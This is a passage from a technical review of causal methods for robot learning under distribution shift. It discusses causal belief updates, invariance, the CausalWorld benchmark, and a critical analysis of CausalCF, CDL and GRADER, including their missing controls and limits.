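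The 2026 framework extends the belief to cover possible shifts as well as states. It splits the dynamics into one mechanism per variable and represents a shift as a table that redistributes a variable's values. The table for reversed paint turns every red into blue and every blue into red. After an action $a$ and an observation $o'$, the new belief in state $s'$ and shift $\sigma$ is

$$b'(s', \sigma) \propto O(s', o') \sum_s b(s, \sigma)\, P(s' \mid s, a; \sigma)$$

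where $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. Ceriscioli and Mohan use the example of a delivery rover that moves to a place where friction, visibility or mechanical stress differs from before. An ordinary planner can't tell which mechanism has changed. A causal one can compare the explanations and plan accordingly.

The blocks example shows how this can help. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief that the new supplier has reversed the colours, and that the supplier doesn't change again. Colour then predicts weight correctly with probability $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, so the robot follows its sensor. Each push reveals the block's true weight. A block whose colour is wrong for its weight under the old scheme is nine times as likely if the colours have been reversed as if they haven't.

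| Wrong colours seen | Belief in reversal | Best rule for the next block | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | follow the sensor | 80% |
| 1 | 69% | follow the sensor | 80% |
| 2 | 95% | follow the opposite of colour | 86% |

As the evidence builds up, the success rate approaches 90%, which no policy that ignores colour can reach.

In the main theorem of the 2026 paper, which concerns whether planning of this kind remains feasible, Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that adding unknown shifts preserves the structure existing POMDP algorithms depend on, for any finite planning horizon. In that structure, the value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief, and the value of the best plan is the highest of finitely many such linear functions. Linearity still holds with unknown shifts because a fixed plan's value is an average over states and shifts, weighted by the belief.

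The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Preserving the structure doesn't make planning fast, because the number of linear functions can still grow very quickly with the horizon. If the possible shifts form a continuous range, each function also has to assign a value to every point in it. The robot must start with a correct graph and a set of shifts to consider. If the real shift isn't in that set, the robot's belief will settle on a wrong explanation.

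Different shifts can also produce the same data. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that has been altered to land heads three-quarters of the time. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or every tail into a head and half of all heads into tails. Both produce the new frequencies, but they would affect an initially biased coin differently.

A further difficulty for safety-critical robots is that failures may be what reveals the shift. Discovering that a supplier has changed from two badly pushed blocks does little harm, but two falls on a staircase can do serious harm.

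### What a robot's own actions reveal

All these methods need causal knowledge from somewhere, and passive observation often can't supply it. Any joint distribution of two variables can be written in either direction:

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

A list of block colours and weights fits equally well whether weight affects colour, colour affects weight, or a third variable affects both. These possibilities differ only in what happens when someone repaints a block. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to new conditions can therefore involve a hidden causal discovery problem.

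With more variables, the independences among them rule out some graphs, but Zeng and colleagues explain that the classic algorithms still return a set of graphs that imply the same independences. Choosing among these graphs requires further assumptions, such as that the noise is additive and independent of the cause.

The algorithms also assume "faithfulness", which means that no two causal influences cancel each other exactly. Good controllers can violate this assumption. If a wheeled robot increases its motor torque by just enough to carry a heavier load at the same speed, load and speed are uncorrelated in its records. An algorithm might then infer that load has no effect on speed, even though a heavier load would slow the robot without the extra torque.

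A robot that learns to push blocks from its own trials has an advantage over a passive observer, because no hidden factor influences both how it pushes and what happens next. If it explores at random, it can measure the effect of pushing harder by comparing hard and gentle pushes in the same observed situation. But it chooses only how to push, not the block's colour, so its experience doesn't separate the effect of colour from the effects of other properties that vary with colour.

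*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) states that an agent's recorded experience is enough to identify the direct causes of the next state and the reward, provided that no unobserved variable influences both a candidate cause and its supposed effect. In the paper's example, an agent pulls a lever to open a door, and a light comes on when the door is open. The reward depends on the door, so the light predicts the reward but adds no information once the agent knows the door's state. A statistical test can therefore rule it out as a direct cause.

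That test works because the agent observes the door. In the block task, the robot observes neither the block's type nor its weight. Colour still predicts whether the block will reach the mark, even after controlling for the push and the force reading. An algorithm that assumes no hidden causes would therefore wrongly draw an arrow from colour to result, and more pushes would only strengthen the apparent evidence for it.

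The robot's designers could resolve this in several ways. If the arm lifted and weighed each block, colour would stop adding information. Training on blocks from suppliers with different painting habits would show that the relation between colour and result is unstable. Designers could also rule out a causal arrow from colour to result because they know that paint doesn't make a block slide. For physical robots, designers' knowledge is often the most reliable of these sources, but it covers only the variables that someone has thought to name.

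### Changed mechanisms and new values

Even a correct graph protects a policy only while the mechanisms that the policy uses stay the same. Suppose the paint does not change, but the force sensor fails and gives random readings. The sensor policy's success rate drops from 80% to 50%, while the colour policy still succeeds 90% of the time. If the sensor fails with probability $t$, the sensor policy's overall success rate is $0.8 - 0.3t$. With a 20% chance of reversed colours, the sensor policy does better than the colour policy only if $t$ is below 20%.

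Field experience suggests that this is a serious concern. In the ANYmal trials, reflective floors and snow corrupted the terrain map although the ground was sound. A policy that steps according to ground height uses a cause of stable footing, but it measures that height only through a sensor, and the mechanism that produces the sensor's readings varies with the surface.

Some researchers make the weaker claim that causal models adapt faster after a change because only a few mechanisms need updating. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020) tested this mathematically in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, for pairs of variables in which one causes the other. When the intervention changes the cause, a model with the correct causal direction adapts faster by a large factor. When the intervention changes the effect, a model with the wrong direction sometimes adapts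 faster. Fast adaptation therefore depends on where the change occurs, as invariance does.

A mechanism can also stay the same and still take values that the policy has never met. If a robot gives a block of mass $m$ a short push, the block slides a distance $d$ before friction stops it. The impulse needed is

$$J = m\sqrt{2 \mu g d}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The formula holds for a 4 kg block as well as for a 1 kg one. A neural network trained on blocks of 1 to 2 kg may fit it closely in that range and depart from it at 4 kg, because nothing in training constrained the network there. The causal graph shows only that mass, friction and distance matter. To extrapolate, the designers need the form of the equation as well, and even that stops helping once the required push exceeds what the motors can deliver.

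### How causal prediction has fared elsewhere

Critics have tested the invariance argument most thoroughly in prediction, where a model outputs a label or a number and takes no actions. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019 to try to find stable relations without knowing the causal graph. The method trains on several environments and searches for a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in all of them. It can reject colour as a predictor of weight if the two match 90% of the time with one supplier and 70% with another, but not if they match 90% of the time with both.

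*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves that, in a linear model, the method needs more training environments than there are dimensions of spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses some of those features can pass the test of invariance and score better in training. In the nonlinear case, a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant on the training data but behave like an ordinarily trained one on data far from the training data, where the method was supposed to help.

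This is a severe limit for a robot with a camera, because images contain very many irrelevant features. Simulators partly help because they can easily generate thousands of environments, but these differ only in the features the designers chose to vary.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared predictors on 16 tasks using real tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. They sorted the features by whether they plausibly cause the outcome, then trained models in some domains and tested them in others. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to causal ones, both in familiar domains and in new ones. The causal models' accuracy also fell at least as much in new domains. Methods designed to exploit invariance did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

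The higher accuracy of the models with all features is compatible with the theory. In the block example, following colour is the better policy on average unless the probability of a reversal exceeds one in eight, and ordinary differences between populations may be much milder than a reversal. The equal falls in accuracy are harder to explain this way, because causal features are meant to keep accuracy stable.

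Defenders of causal prediction can reply that the tables probably omit important causes. When some direct causes are missing, the invariance argument doesn't apply, and the relation between the remaining causes and the outcome may not be stable. Nastl and Hardt also had to judge which features were causal, but their conclusions held when they changed the classification. The reply defends the theory but limits its usefulness, because measurement is normally incomplete outside the laboratory.

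Robots differ from these datasets in ways that could favour causal methods. Physical laws are more stable than the relation between, say, education and income, and engineers know many of the direct causes of a robot's motion. A robot can also run experiments. But it often has to infer friction, load and contact from imperfect sensors, so some causes are missing from its data too. Its policy also affects its later observations, so a small error in one step can carry it into conditions that no prediction dataset would include.

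## Simulation tests of causal representations in block manipulation

Moving blocks in a simulator suits causal methods well, because experiments cost almost nothing and researchers can set each variable directly.

### The CausalWorld benchmark

Ahmed and colleagues built CausalWorld for experiments of this kind. It simulates TriFinger, an open-source robot that a laboratory can build for about $5,000. The robot has to move blocks until they fill a goal shape, and it gets ten seconds per block. In the easiest tasks it pushes one block to a place on the floor ("pushing") or lifts one to a set height ("picking"). The hardest tasks involve towers and irregular structures. The policy can use camera images, but most studies instead give it numbers for the joint angles and speeds, each block's size, position and motion, and the goal. These numbers don't include the block's mass or the floor's friction.

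The table gives some of its training ranges (A) and out-of-distribution test ranges (B).

| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 15–45 g | 45–100 g |
| Block side | 5.5–7.5 cm | 7.5–9.5 cm |
| Floor friction | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gravity | 7–10 m/s² | 4–7 m/s² |
| Goal height in picking | 8–20 cm | 20–25 cm |

The ranges meet without overlapping, so a 46 g block counts as out-of-distribution even for a policy that trained on 45 g blocks. Some tests in range B are therefore only slightly harder than training.

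The score, called fractional success, is the share of the goal's volume that the blocks fill:

$$\text{fractional success} = \frac{\sum_i \text{vol}(O_i \cap G_i)}{\sum_i \text{vol}(G_i)}$$

where $O_i$ is the space that block $i$ occupies and $G_i$ is its place in the goal. A 6.5 cm cube that stops 1.3 cm short along one side scores 0.8. An average of 0.8 over 200 episodes could mean that every block stopped 1.3 cm short, or that 160 blocks landed perfectly and 40 missed completely. For safety these are very different results, and the average doesn't distinguish them.

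Ahmed and colleagues defined twelve test protocols, numbered P0 to P11. In each protocol, certain variables get new values at the start of every episode and the rest stay at their defaults. "Pose" means position and orientation.

| What changes | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | P0 | |
| Block mass | P1 | P2 |
| Block size | P3 | |
| Block's starting pose | P4 | |
| Goal pose | P5 | |
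| Starting pose and goal pose | | P6 |
| Starting pose, goal pose and mass | P7 | P8 |
| Starting pose, goal pose, mass and floor friction | | P9 |
| All variables | P10 | P11 |

Only five of the twelve protocols use range B. One of these changes only mass, and the other four change the starting pose along with something else. A low score in P9 therefore can't show whether friction was the problem.

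### What 180 baseline agents learned

To find out how training conditions affect generalisation, Ahmed and colleagues trained policies on four tasks, using three standard reinforcement learning algorithms and three training schedules. They trained each combination with five random seeds, which made 180 agents, none of which used a causal representation. The seed sets the random numbers used in training, and changing it alone can produce a policy of quite different quality.

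Agents trained on the first schedule, which never changed the environment, did well at pushing under the training conditions. They also coped with new starting positions in range A, probably because they had already knocked the block into many places during training, but they did badly when the goal moved. Agents trained on the second schedule, which drew a new goal from range A in every episode, performed similarly but handled new goals well. Given enough training, the algorithms could solve all three single-block tasks. None learned to stack two blocks, and their scores below 0.5 suggest that they only pushed the lower block into place.

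The third schedule varied everything at once within range A, an extreme form of domain randomisation. These agents learned almost nothing, even after 100 million training steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the task may have needed more training, or that no single way of moving may work for every combination of mass, friction and the other hidden variables. The networks had no memory, so they had little chance of inferring a block's mass from how it had just responded to a push. The result is weak evidence about domain randomisation in general, which has succeeded on walking robots.

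If the second explanation is right, a policy should do better once it has an estimate of the hidden variables. Causal representations are one way to supply such an estimate.

### Experiments that isolate one factor

*Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) trained the simulated TriFinger to discover hidden properties by experiment. When a pushed block doesn't move, it may be heavy or the floor may be rough. Lifting the block is a better test of its weight because the result doesn't depend on the floor. The method searches for actions like this without a human telling it which property matters.

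The search tries 30 sequences of six actions at a time and applies each sequence to every training block. It then sorts the blocks' movements into two clusters, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and scores the sequence by

$$\min_{o \in C_1,\, o' \in C_2} d(o, o') \;-\; \max_{o, o'' \in C_1} d(o, o'') \;-\; \max_{o', o''' \in C_2} d(o', o''')$$

where $d$ measures how much two movements differ. The score is high when the blocks behave in two clearly distinct ways, with little variation inside each group. Sontakke and colleagues assume that causes act independently, so that a movement with a single cause is simpler to describe than one with several. The three best sequences shape the next batch, and the search runs for ten rounds.

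Each block then gets one binary digit, for example 0 for light and 1 for heavy. To find a second factor, the program searches again within each group, which holds the first factor constant. The robot learned to grasp and lift blocks to compare their masses, and to roll them to tell spheres from cubes. The number of searches roughly doubles with each factor. Three factors take 7 searches and twenty would take about a million, and Sontakke and colleagues accept that the method would not scale to hundreds of factors.

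They then tested whether the digits help a policy place a block in a given position and orientation. They trained the policy on blocks of 0.1 to 0.5 kg, with the digit for mass appended to its observations, and tested it on blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg. Over ten seeds, it clearly outperformed a policy trained on the same blocks without the digit. The gap widened when block size also varied.

The single digit labels both test blocks "heavy", as it did the heavier training blocks, so the policy couldn't use it to distinguish 0.75 kg from 0.5 kg. The result suggests that even a rough indication of mass is useful to a policy. It doesn't show that the indication has to come from causal discovery, because no comparison policy received the same digit from another source, such as a scale.

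### Counterfactual prediction

A neural network can also learn to estimate hidden properties from a prediction task. In *CoPhy*, Baradel, Neverova and colleagues (2019) gave a network a video of a simulated physical event, such as a tower of blocks falling over. They then gave it a changed starting position, with one block moved or removed, and had it predict where the objects would end up. The objects' masses and friction were the same in both versions, but no single image revealed them.

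CoPhy's network follows the three-step procedure for counterfactuals that da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe. The first part of the network compresses the original event into a vector for each object. The second part predicts the new outcome from these vectors and the changed starting position. Training corrects only the predictions, so the vectors come to contain information about mass and friction only if it improves the predictions.

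For colliding objects, the mean squared error was 0.17, against 0.70 for each of two networks given only the changed start. For towers of three blocks, the gain was much smaller (0.29 against 0.32 and 0.33). Those networks had less information, so the comparison shows that observing the first event helps, but not what the vectors contain. To test that, Baradel and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to recover each object's mass and friction from its vector. Each property had two possible values, and the classifier got both right in about two-thirds of cases, compared with a quarter expected from guessing.

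CoPhy makes predictions but does not control a robot. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) adapts it for a policy in CausalWorld and names the result CausalCF. The paper calls CausalCF the first "complete" causal method for complex robot tasks because it uses observations, interventions and counterfactuals and stores what it learns in a causal representation. "Complete" refers to these components and doesn't mean that CausalCF recovers a full causal model.

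### How CausalCF works

CausalCF replaces CoPhy's images with CausalWorld's list of numbers, 56 for each block at each time step. In the first phase, a predictor learns from pairs of short recordings:

1. A pretrained policy that comes with CausalWorld controls the robot for 30 time steps.
2. The program changes the goal and records one observation.
3. The predictor compresses the first recording into a vector, then uses the vector and the new observation to predict the next 29 steps.
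4. The pretrained policy acts on the new goal for 29 steps, and the training algorithm adjusts the predictor to reduce its error.

This happens 40 times in each of 15 rounds, and the program also changes the block's mass in each round.

In the second phase, the program appends the vector to every observation and trains a new policy with soft actor-critic, one of the algorithms in the baseline study. The goal changes every episode. After 1.5 million steps, the program returns to the first phase every 500,000 steps to update the vector, up to a total of 7 million steps.

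The adaptation changed what the predictor has to learn. In CoPhy, the intervention moves a block and physics determines the rest, whereas in CausalCF it changes the goal, which affects the block only through the policy's response. The predictor doesn't receive the robot's actions, so it has to predict what the pretrained policy will do. Its vector may therefore reflect that policy's behavior as much as the block's mass.

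The published algorithm also lists no reset between the two recordings. Unless the routine that changes the goal resets the scene, the second recording starts where the first one ended, with the block already moved. The predictor would then learn what happens next under a new goal, rather than the counterfactual outcome from the original start.

### Results on pushing and picking

He and colleagues compared four agents on pushing, adding one component at a time.

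| Agent | Goals in training | Appended vector | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | fixed | none | above 0.9 after about 1.5 million steps |
| Varied goals | varied | none | about 0.8 after 7 million steps |
| Varied goals and vector | varied | never updated | levelled off sooner than full CausalCF |
| Full CausalCF | varied | updated every 500,000 steps | about the same final score as the plain agent |

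Each agent then ran for 200 episodes in every protocol. Full CausalCF matched or beat the other three agents in 10 of the 12 protocols. All four agents did worse in range B than in range A, and worse when the block's starting pose changed.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues used the vector learned on pushing to train a new agent on picking. This agent reached a training score above 0.9, while an agent without the vector reached about 0.8. It equalled or beat that agent in 8 of the 12 protocols. He and colleagues conclude that the vector captures causal mechanisms that stay the same across tasks.

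These counts include ties, and they don't show how the agents compare under the larger shifts. If both of the protocols that full CausalCF lost used range B, it led or tied in only three of the five range B protocols. On picking, the agent with the vector could have lost four of those five and still led or tied in eight overall.

The score also depends on speed. He and colleagues report "full integrated" fractional success, whereas the baseline study measured success at the end of each episode. *Causal Inference as an Inductive Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdallah, Park and colleagues, 2025), a student project that used the CausalCF code, describes the integrated score as an average over all time steps. By that definition, if a robot takes three seconds of a ten-second episode to push a block exactly into place and then leaves it there, it scores about 0.7. A robot that takes six seconds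 scores about 0.4, although the block ends up in the same place.

Another possible explanation for full CausalCF's higher scores under shifted conditions is that it had simply learned to push better. It already outperformed the agent with varied goals in the conditions that both had trained on. Showing greater robustness would also require a smaller drop in performance from familiar to shifted conditions.

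### What the appended vector can contain

In Causal Curiosity, the robot repeats its experiments on each new block, so the appended digits describe that block. He et al. describe no such step for CausalCF. They append the vector from the first phase to all the observations in the second, which implies that it stays the same from block to block until the next update.

If so, the vector can't tell the policy anything about the block it is handling. The first layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, called a bias. With observation $o$ and appended vector $z$, it computes

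$$W_o\, o + W_z\, z + b$$

When $z$ never changes, $W_z z$ is itself a constant, and the layer is equivalent to

$$W_o\, o + b', \qquad b' = W_z\, z + b$$

An ordinary network can learn $b'$ without the vector. A constant input may still speed up or slow down training, but it contains no information about whether the current block is heavy. This reading also fits He and colleagues' remark that the policy has to relearn part of its task after each update, since a new $z$ shifts the first layer's output for every observation.

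The program may recalculate the vector for each block, although the paper does not mention this. The vector could then contain the block's mass, but the comparison would be unfair in another way, because the predictor was trained on blocks of different masses while the agents without a vector were not exposed to any variation in mass before the tests. An advantage in the protocols that change mass might then come from this extra training. CoPhy's linear classifier could have shown whether the vector contains mass, but He and colleagues report no such check.

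### Missing controls and unreported seeds

The agents with a vector had several advantages over the others, and only some of these have anything to do with causality. Each could be tested separately:

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Any additional input | a meaningless vector of the same length |
| Practice with varied mass | an agent without a vector, trained on varied goals and masses |
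| Recordings of a skilled policy | a vector from an ordinary predictor trained on the same recordings |
| Knowledge of the block's mass | an agent that receives the true mass |

He and colleagues ran none of these four comparisons. The comparison with a meaningless vector matters most if the real vector is constant, because it would show whether the vector's content has any effect.

They also don't report how many training runs lie behind each result. The baseline study averaged over five seeds and Causal Curiosity over ten. Two hundred test episodes give a precise score for one trained network, but they don't measure how much the score would change if the same method were trained again. Testing in twelve protocols doesn't make up for this, because all twelve use the same trained networks, and a lucky training run could raise an agent's score in most of them at once.

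The picking result would be weak evidence even if the protocols were independent. If the two agents were equally good and never tied, the agent with the vector would lead in at least 8 of 12 protocols about 19% of the time. Counting ties in its favour makes such a result more likely.

In one set of experiments, agents with an appended vector learned pushing and picking better than agents without one, and they scored at least as well in most of the tests. The experiments don't establish that the vector captured invariant causal mechanisms, or that its content caused the gain.

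None of these tests used a physical robot, and He and colleagues leave transfer to hardware for future work. The dissertation behind the paper, *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2022), assumes that CausalWorld models real physics accurately and therefore treats success in the simulator as a sign that the method is feasible for real tasks. The reality gap makes this a strong assumption. Hardware could test only some of the protocols, because a laboratory can change a block's mass but not gravity. Other researchers have since adapted CausalWorld for a study with a physical robot.

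### A re-run and a later study

Abdallah and colleagues trained CausalCF on picking, using the official code and nearly the same settings. They report that the causal agents beat the non-causal ones in several out-of-distribution tests and that every agent did badly under severe changes. This is some evidence that the gain wasn't a single lucky result. But the project was coursework, and because it used the original software, it would have inherited any flaw in the design. Abdallah and colleagues also describe the full CausalCF agent inconsistently, writing in one section that it used interventions and in another that it trained without explicit ones. They say that they didn't aim to measure the advantage of causal methods definitively. They also tried to include stacking, but a software error prevented any training on it.

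Wang (2024), in *Exploring CausalWorld*, obtained good results in the same simulator without a causal representation. Wang trained agents to push blocks, varying the block's size, its weight or the goal, with ten seeds for each learning curve. The weights ran up to 500 g, five times the top of CausalWorld's range B. For both size and weight, training worked best when it began with a fixed value and then switched to the full range. The resulting policies generalised at least as well as those trained on the full range from the start, including on values outside that range. A staged schedule might therefore have helped the baseline agents that learned nothing under full variation, though Wang varied only one property at a time.

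Wang also found that adding variables such as weight and friction to the observations could worsen performance, and so left them out. The suggested explanation is that these variables distract the network from the block and the goal. If knowing the true weight doesn't help a policy push a block, estimating the weight probably doesn't explain CausalCF's gain on that task. But this evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different ranges of weight.

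Another of Wang's experiments is relevant to the transfer from pushing to picking. An agent first learned to grasp a block, then trained on pushing it to random goals. It performed about as well as an agent that had first trained on pushing to a fixed goal, and its first stage took only a tenth as long as the other agent's. The agent carried over ordinary network weights, without counterfactuals or a causal model. Both tasks use the same robot and block and require bringing the fingers to the block, so many kinds of learning would transfer between them.

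## Simulation tests of learned causal graphs

The contents of CausalCF's appended vector are hard to interpret, but other methods learn an explicit graph of which variables affect which. In a simulator, researchers often know the true graph, so they can count a method's mistakes and see how much those mistakes worsen the robot's performance.

### From a dense model to a sparse one

These methods start from a list of variables, such as the position of each object and the angle of each joint. A dynamics model predicts the next value of every variable from the current values and the robot's action. An ordinary "dense" network can use every input for every prediction. Training makes the network sparse by identifying which inputs each prediction needs and blocking the rest. The robot can then plan with the sparse model, or a policy can train on data the model generates.

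Suppose an arm pushes a cube along a table while a ball lies some way off. Let $x$ be the cube's position, $a$ the distance the arm pushes it in one step, and $y$ the ball's distance from its usual place. The true rule is $x' = x + a$. A dense model fitted to noisy recordings might instead learn

$$x' = x + a + 0.02\,y$$

In training, the ball is never more than 10 cm from its usual place, so the false term adds at most 2 mm and a check on held-out recordings would hardly detect it. If someone then moves the ball a metre away, the prediction error grows by 2 cm at every step and reaches 10 cm after five steps. A sparse model has no term for $y$, so its prediction for the cube stays the same.

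This protection depends on the ball staying out of the cube's way. If the ball rolls into the cube's path, it affects the cube, and the sparse model wrongly predicts that the cube will pass straight through the ball.

### A test for every link

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, use a statistical test to decide on each link. Their method, CDL, makes two predictions of variable $j$. One uses the action and the whole state, and the other leaves out variable $i$. The score of the link from $i$ to $j$ is the average advantage of the full prediction:

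$$\text{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

CDL keeps the link if the score reaches a threshold. To avoid training a network for every pair of variables, it trains one network per predicted variable and masks different inputs in turn.

Like other causal discovery methods, CDL needs assumptions, including that the robot observes the full state and that variables don't affect one another within a single time step. The state variables also can't contain the same information twice. If they include both the joint angles and the gripper position that follows from them, leaving out either one doesn't make the prediction worse, so the test may reject both as causes.

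CDL also uses the finished graph to determine what the robot can ignore when it plans. It keeps the variables that the robot's actions can change and any others that influence those variables, and drops the rest, such as the time on a wall clock.

The main robot test used a simulated arm at a table with three cubes: one it could move, one fixed in place and one that moved at random. Three markers also drifted, but nothing could touch them. The simulator supplied all 23 state variables directly. To collect useful data, Wang and colleagues rewarded the arm for reaching situations where the full model predicted better than the sparse one, since this usually meant the graph was wrong.

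The researchers then moved the markers to unfamiliar places and measured how well each model predicted everything else. Nothing else depends on the markers, so this shift fits the method's assumptions exactly. CDL kept most of its accuracy, but the accuracy of dense models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex environments. Policies that planned with CDL also did best in the shifted conditions. The model results are averages over three seeds. One of the three CDL models for the arm included a false link from a marker, which slightly reduced accuracy.

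In a second environment, ten objects affect one another's colours but their positions are irrelevant. The positions had a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and 1,000 in the main test. One of the dense models, a graph neural network, performed about as well as CDL when the test standard deviation was 10, a thousand times the training value. On the arm, however, the same kind of network failed once the markers moved by about the length of the table.

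CDL's own errors matter more for safety. The arm's graph has 552 possible links, and CDL judged 90.2% of them correctly. Nearly all of its roughly 54 mistakes were missed links. CDL found only 61% of the true links, compared with 46% for a rival method that learns the graph by penalising links, but 98% of the links CDL found were real. It missed many of the links from the fixed cube and the randomly moving cube to the arm, because the arm seldom touched those cubes. A planner without these links can't predict that the arm will hit something.

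These figures may also somewhat overstate the accuracy of the learned graphs, because Wang and colleagues scored each trained model using the threshold that gave the best match with the true graph. Nobody would have the true graph for a real robot.

Sparse models help little when everything affects everything else. In a grid world where five objects push one another, the true graph was dense, because even a light object can block a heavy one against a wall. CDL learned this graph correctly but had no advantage over a dense model. Objects on a crowded warehouse shelf might interact just as densely.

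CDL also keeps every variable the robot can control, although many tasks involve only one or two of them, as *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. That paper's method also learns which variables affect the reward and uses this to choose a smaller set for each task.

### Finding the graph while learning the task

Some causal links show up only after a robot has partly learned its task. For example, a locked door opens only if the robot is standing near it with the key. A robot that moves at random will rarely be there with the key, so the key may appear to have no effect on the door in its recordings.

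Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, therefore alternate between finding the graph and practising the task. Their method, GRADER, treats the unknown graph $\mathcal{G}$ as a hidden variable and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\mathcal{G} \mid \tau)} \sum_t \Big[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \mathcal{G}) + \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g, \mathcal{G})\Big] - \text{KL}\big[q(\mathcal{G} \mid \tau) \,\|\, p(\mathcal{G})\big]$$

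where $\tau$ is a recorded episode, $g$ is its goal and $q$ is the current estimate of the graph. The sum favours graphs that allow accurate predictions and actions that lead to the goal. The KL term measures how far the estimate departs from a prior belief $p(\mathcal{G})$, and with the prior used here it amounts to a penalty on each link.

GRADER runs in a loop. The planner tries random action sequences in the current model and carries out the first action of the best one. The program then adds the result to its records, retests the links for statistical independence, and retrains a small network for each variable, with only that variable's apparent causes as inputs.

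The researchers built three simulated environments. In Stack, a robot arranges objects to match a goal. In Unlock, an agent fetches a key to open a door. In Crash, an agent tries to cause a collision between a car and a pedestrian, a task that could help find dangerous traffic situations. Each environment has a test that breaks a correlation from training. In Unlock, for example, the key and door always share a row in the training goals but not in the test. Another test adds objects, such as a second door, or five blocks to stack when training had at most two.

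The table gives average test rewards. "All links" is GRADER with every possible link switched on, "random data" is a version that relies on recordings of random behaviour, and PETS is an established planning method that uses dense networks.

| Task | Test | GRADER | All links | Random data | PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | as in training | 95.6 | 92.9 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| Stack | correlation broken | 97.6 | 86.0 | 95.4 | 77.7 |
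| Stack | more objects | 93.7 | 75.7 | 81.4 | 73.7 |
| Unlock | as in training | 64.2 | 63.8 | 13.8 | 59.5 |
| Unlock | correlation broken | 61.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| Unlock | more objects | 82.1 | 53.7 | 11.7 | 28.3 |
| Crash | as in training | 91.5 | 69.8 | 13.1 | 52.3 |
| Crash | correlation broken | 84.3 | 52.6 | 30.2 | 44.6 |
| Crash | more objects | 84.7 | 42.0 | 14.9 | 37.1 |

GRADER and its all-links version differ only in the graph, which makes comparing them unusually informative. In Unlock, they did equally well under training conditions, but when the correlation was broken, GRADER's score fell by 3 points and the other version's by 45. This is good evidence that removing false links protects a model when a correlation changes. In Crash, GRADER was already 22 points ahead before the shift, so only part of its later lead reflects greater robustness.

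Missing links hurt performance more than extra ones. The all-links version of Unlock worked well until the correlation broke, whereas the random-data version failed even under training conditions. Random data may also have produced poor predictions for reasons other than the graph, so the 50-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of missing links. To test extra links more directly, the researchers ran Unlock with a series of fixed graphs between GRADER's best one and the full one. Reward after the correlation broke increased with the graph's correctness.

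A correct graph isn't enough by itself, because the robot still has to learn how strongly each cause acts and how to respond. The researchers gave the true graph to ICIN, an imitation-learning method, but it scored only 32.7 in Unlock once the correlation no longer held.

GRADER comes with a performance guarantee, but it is weak for long tasks. If the model's predictions are off by at most $\epsilon$ (in total variation, a distance between probability distributions), the value of the resulting policy is within

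$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

of the best possible value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 9,900. The reward is at most 1 per step, so no value can exceed 100, and the guarantee provides no information unless $\epsilon$ is below about 1%.

The simulator again supplied predefined variables. Ding and colleagues also say that estimating an explicit graph scales poorly with the number of variables.

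### Training against a hidden common cause

*Seeing is not Believing*, the 2023 paper with the door-opening task, starts from the hidden common cause that produces a correlation. Ding and colleagues consider every distribution $P$ of that cause within a distance $\sigma$ of the training distribution $P^c$, and look for the policy with the best worst-case value:

$$\mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^c) = \{P : \rho(P, P^c) \le \sigma\}, \qquad \tilde{V}^{\pi,\sigma}(s) = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^c)} \tilde{V}^{\pi,P}(s)$$

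Here $\rho$ measures the distance between two distributions.

Their proof that this can beat ordinary worst-case training uses a tiny artificial task that works like a pair of switches. The agent's first action sets one switch, and a hidden cause sets the other. The agent then earns a point at each step if the switches match. In training, the hidden cause always leaves its switch off, so the agent learns to leave its own off too.

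If the hidden cause can turn its switch on with a probability of up to 0.8, the trained policy could lose 80% of the later points. A policy that chooses at random gets half of them whatever happens. Ordinary worst-case training doesn't find the random policy because it allows for disturbances to the state in general, not for this particular switch. The theorem states that, for large enough shifts in the hidden cause, there are tasks where the gap is at least an eighth of a point per step. It doesn't show that robots often face such tasks. The random policy also gets only half the later points, which would be unacceptable in a safety-critical task.

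The practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, never estimates the hidden cause. It picks one variable $i$ in a recorded state $s_t$ and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state $s_k$, chosen by

$$k = \arg\max_k \frac{\|s_t^i - s_k^i\|^2}{\sum_{\neg i} \|s_t^{\neg i} - s_k^{\neg i}\|^2}$$

The method selects a state that differs a lot in variable $i$ and little in the other variables (written $\neg i$). A learned causal model then predicts the next state and the reward, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

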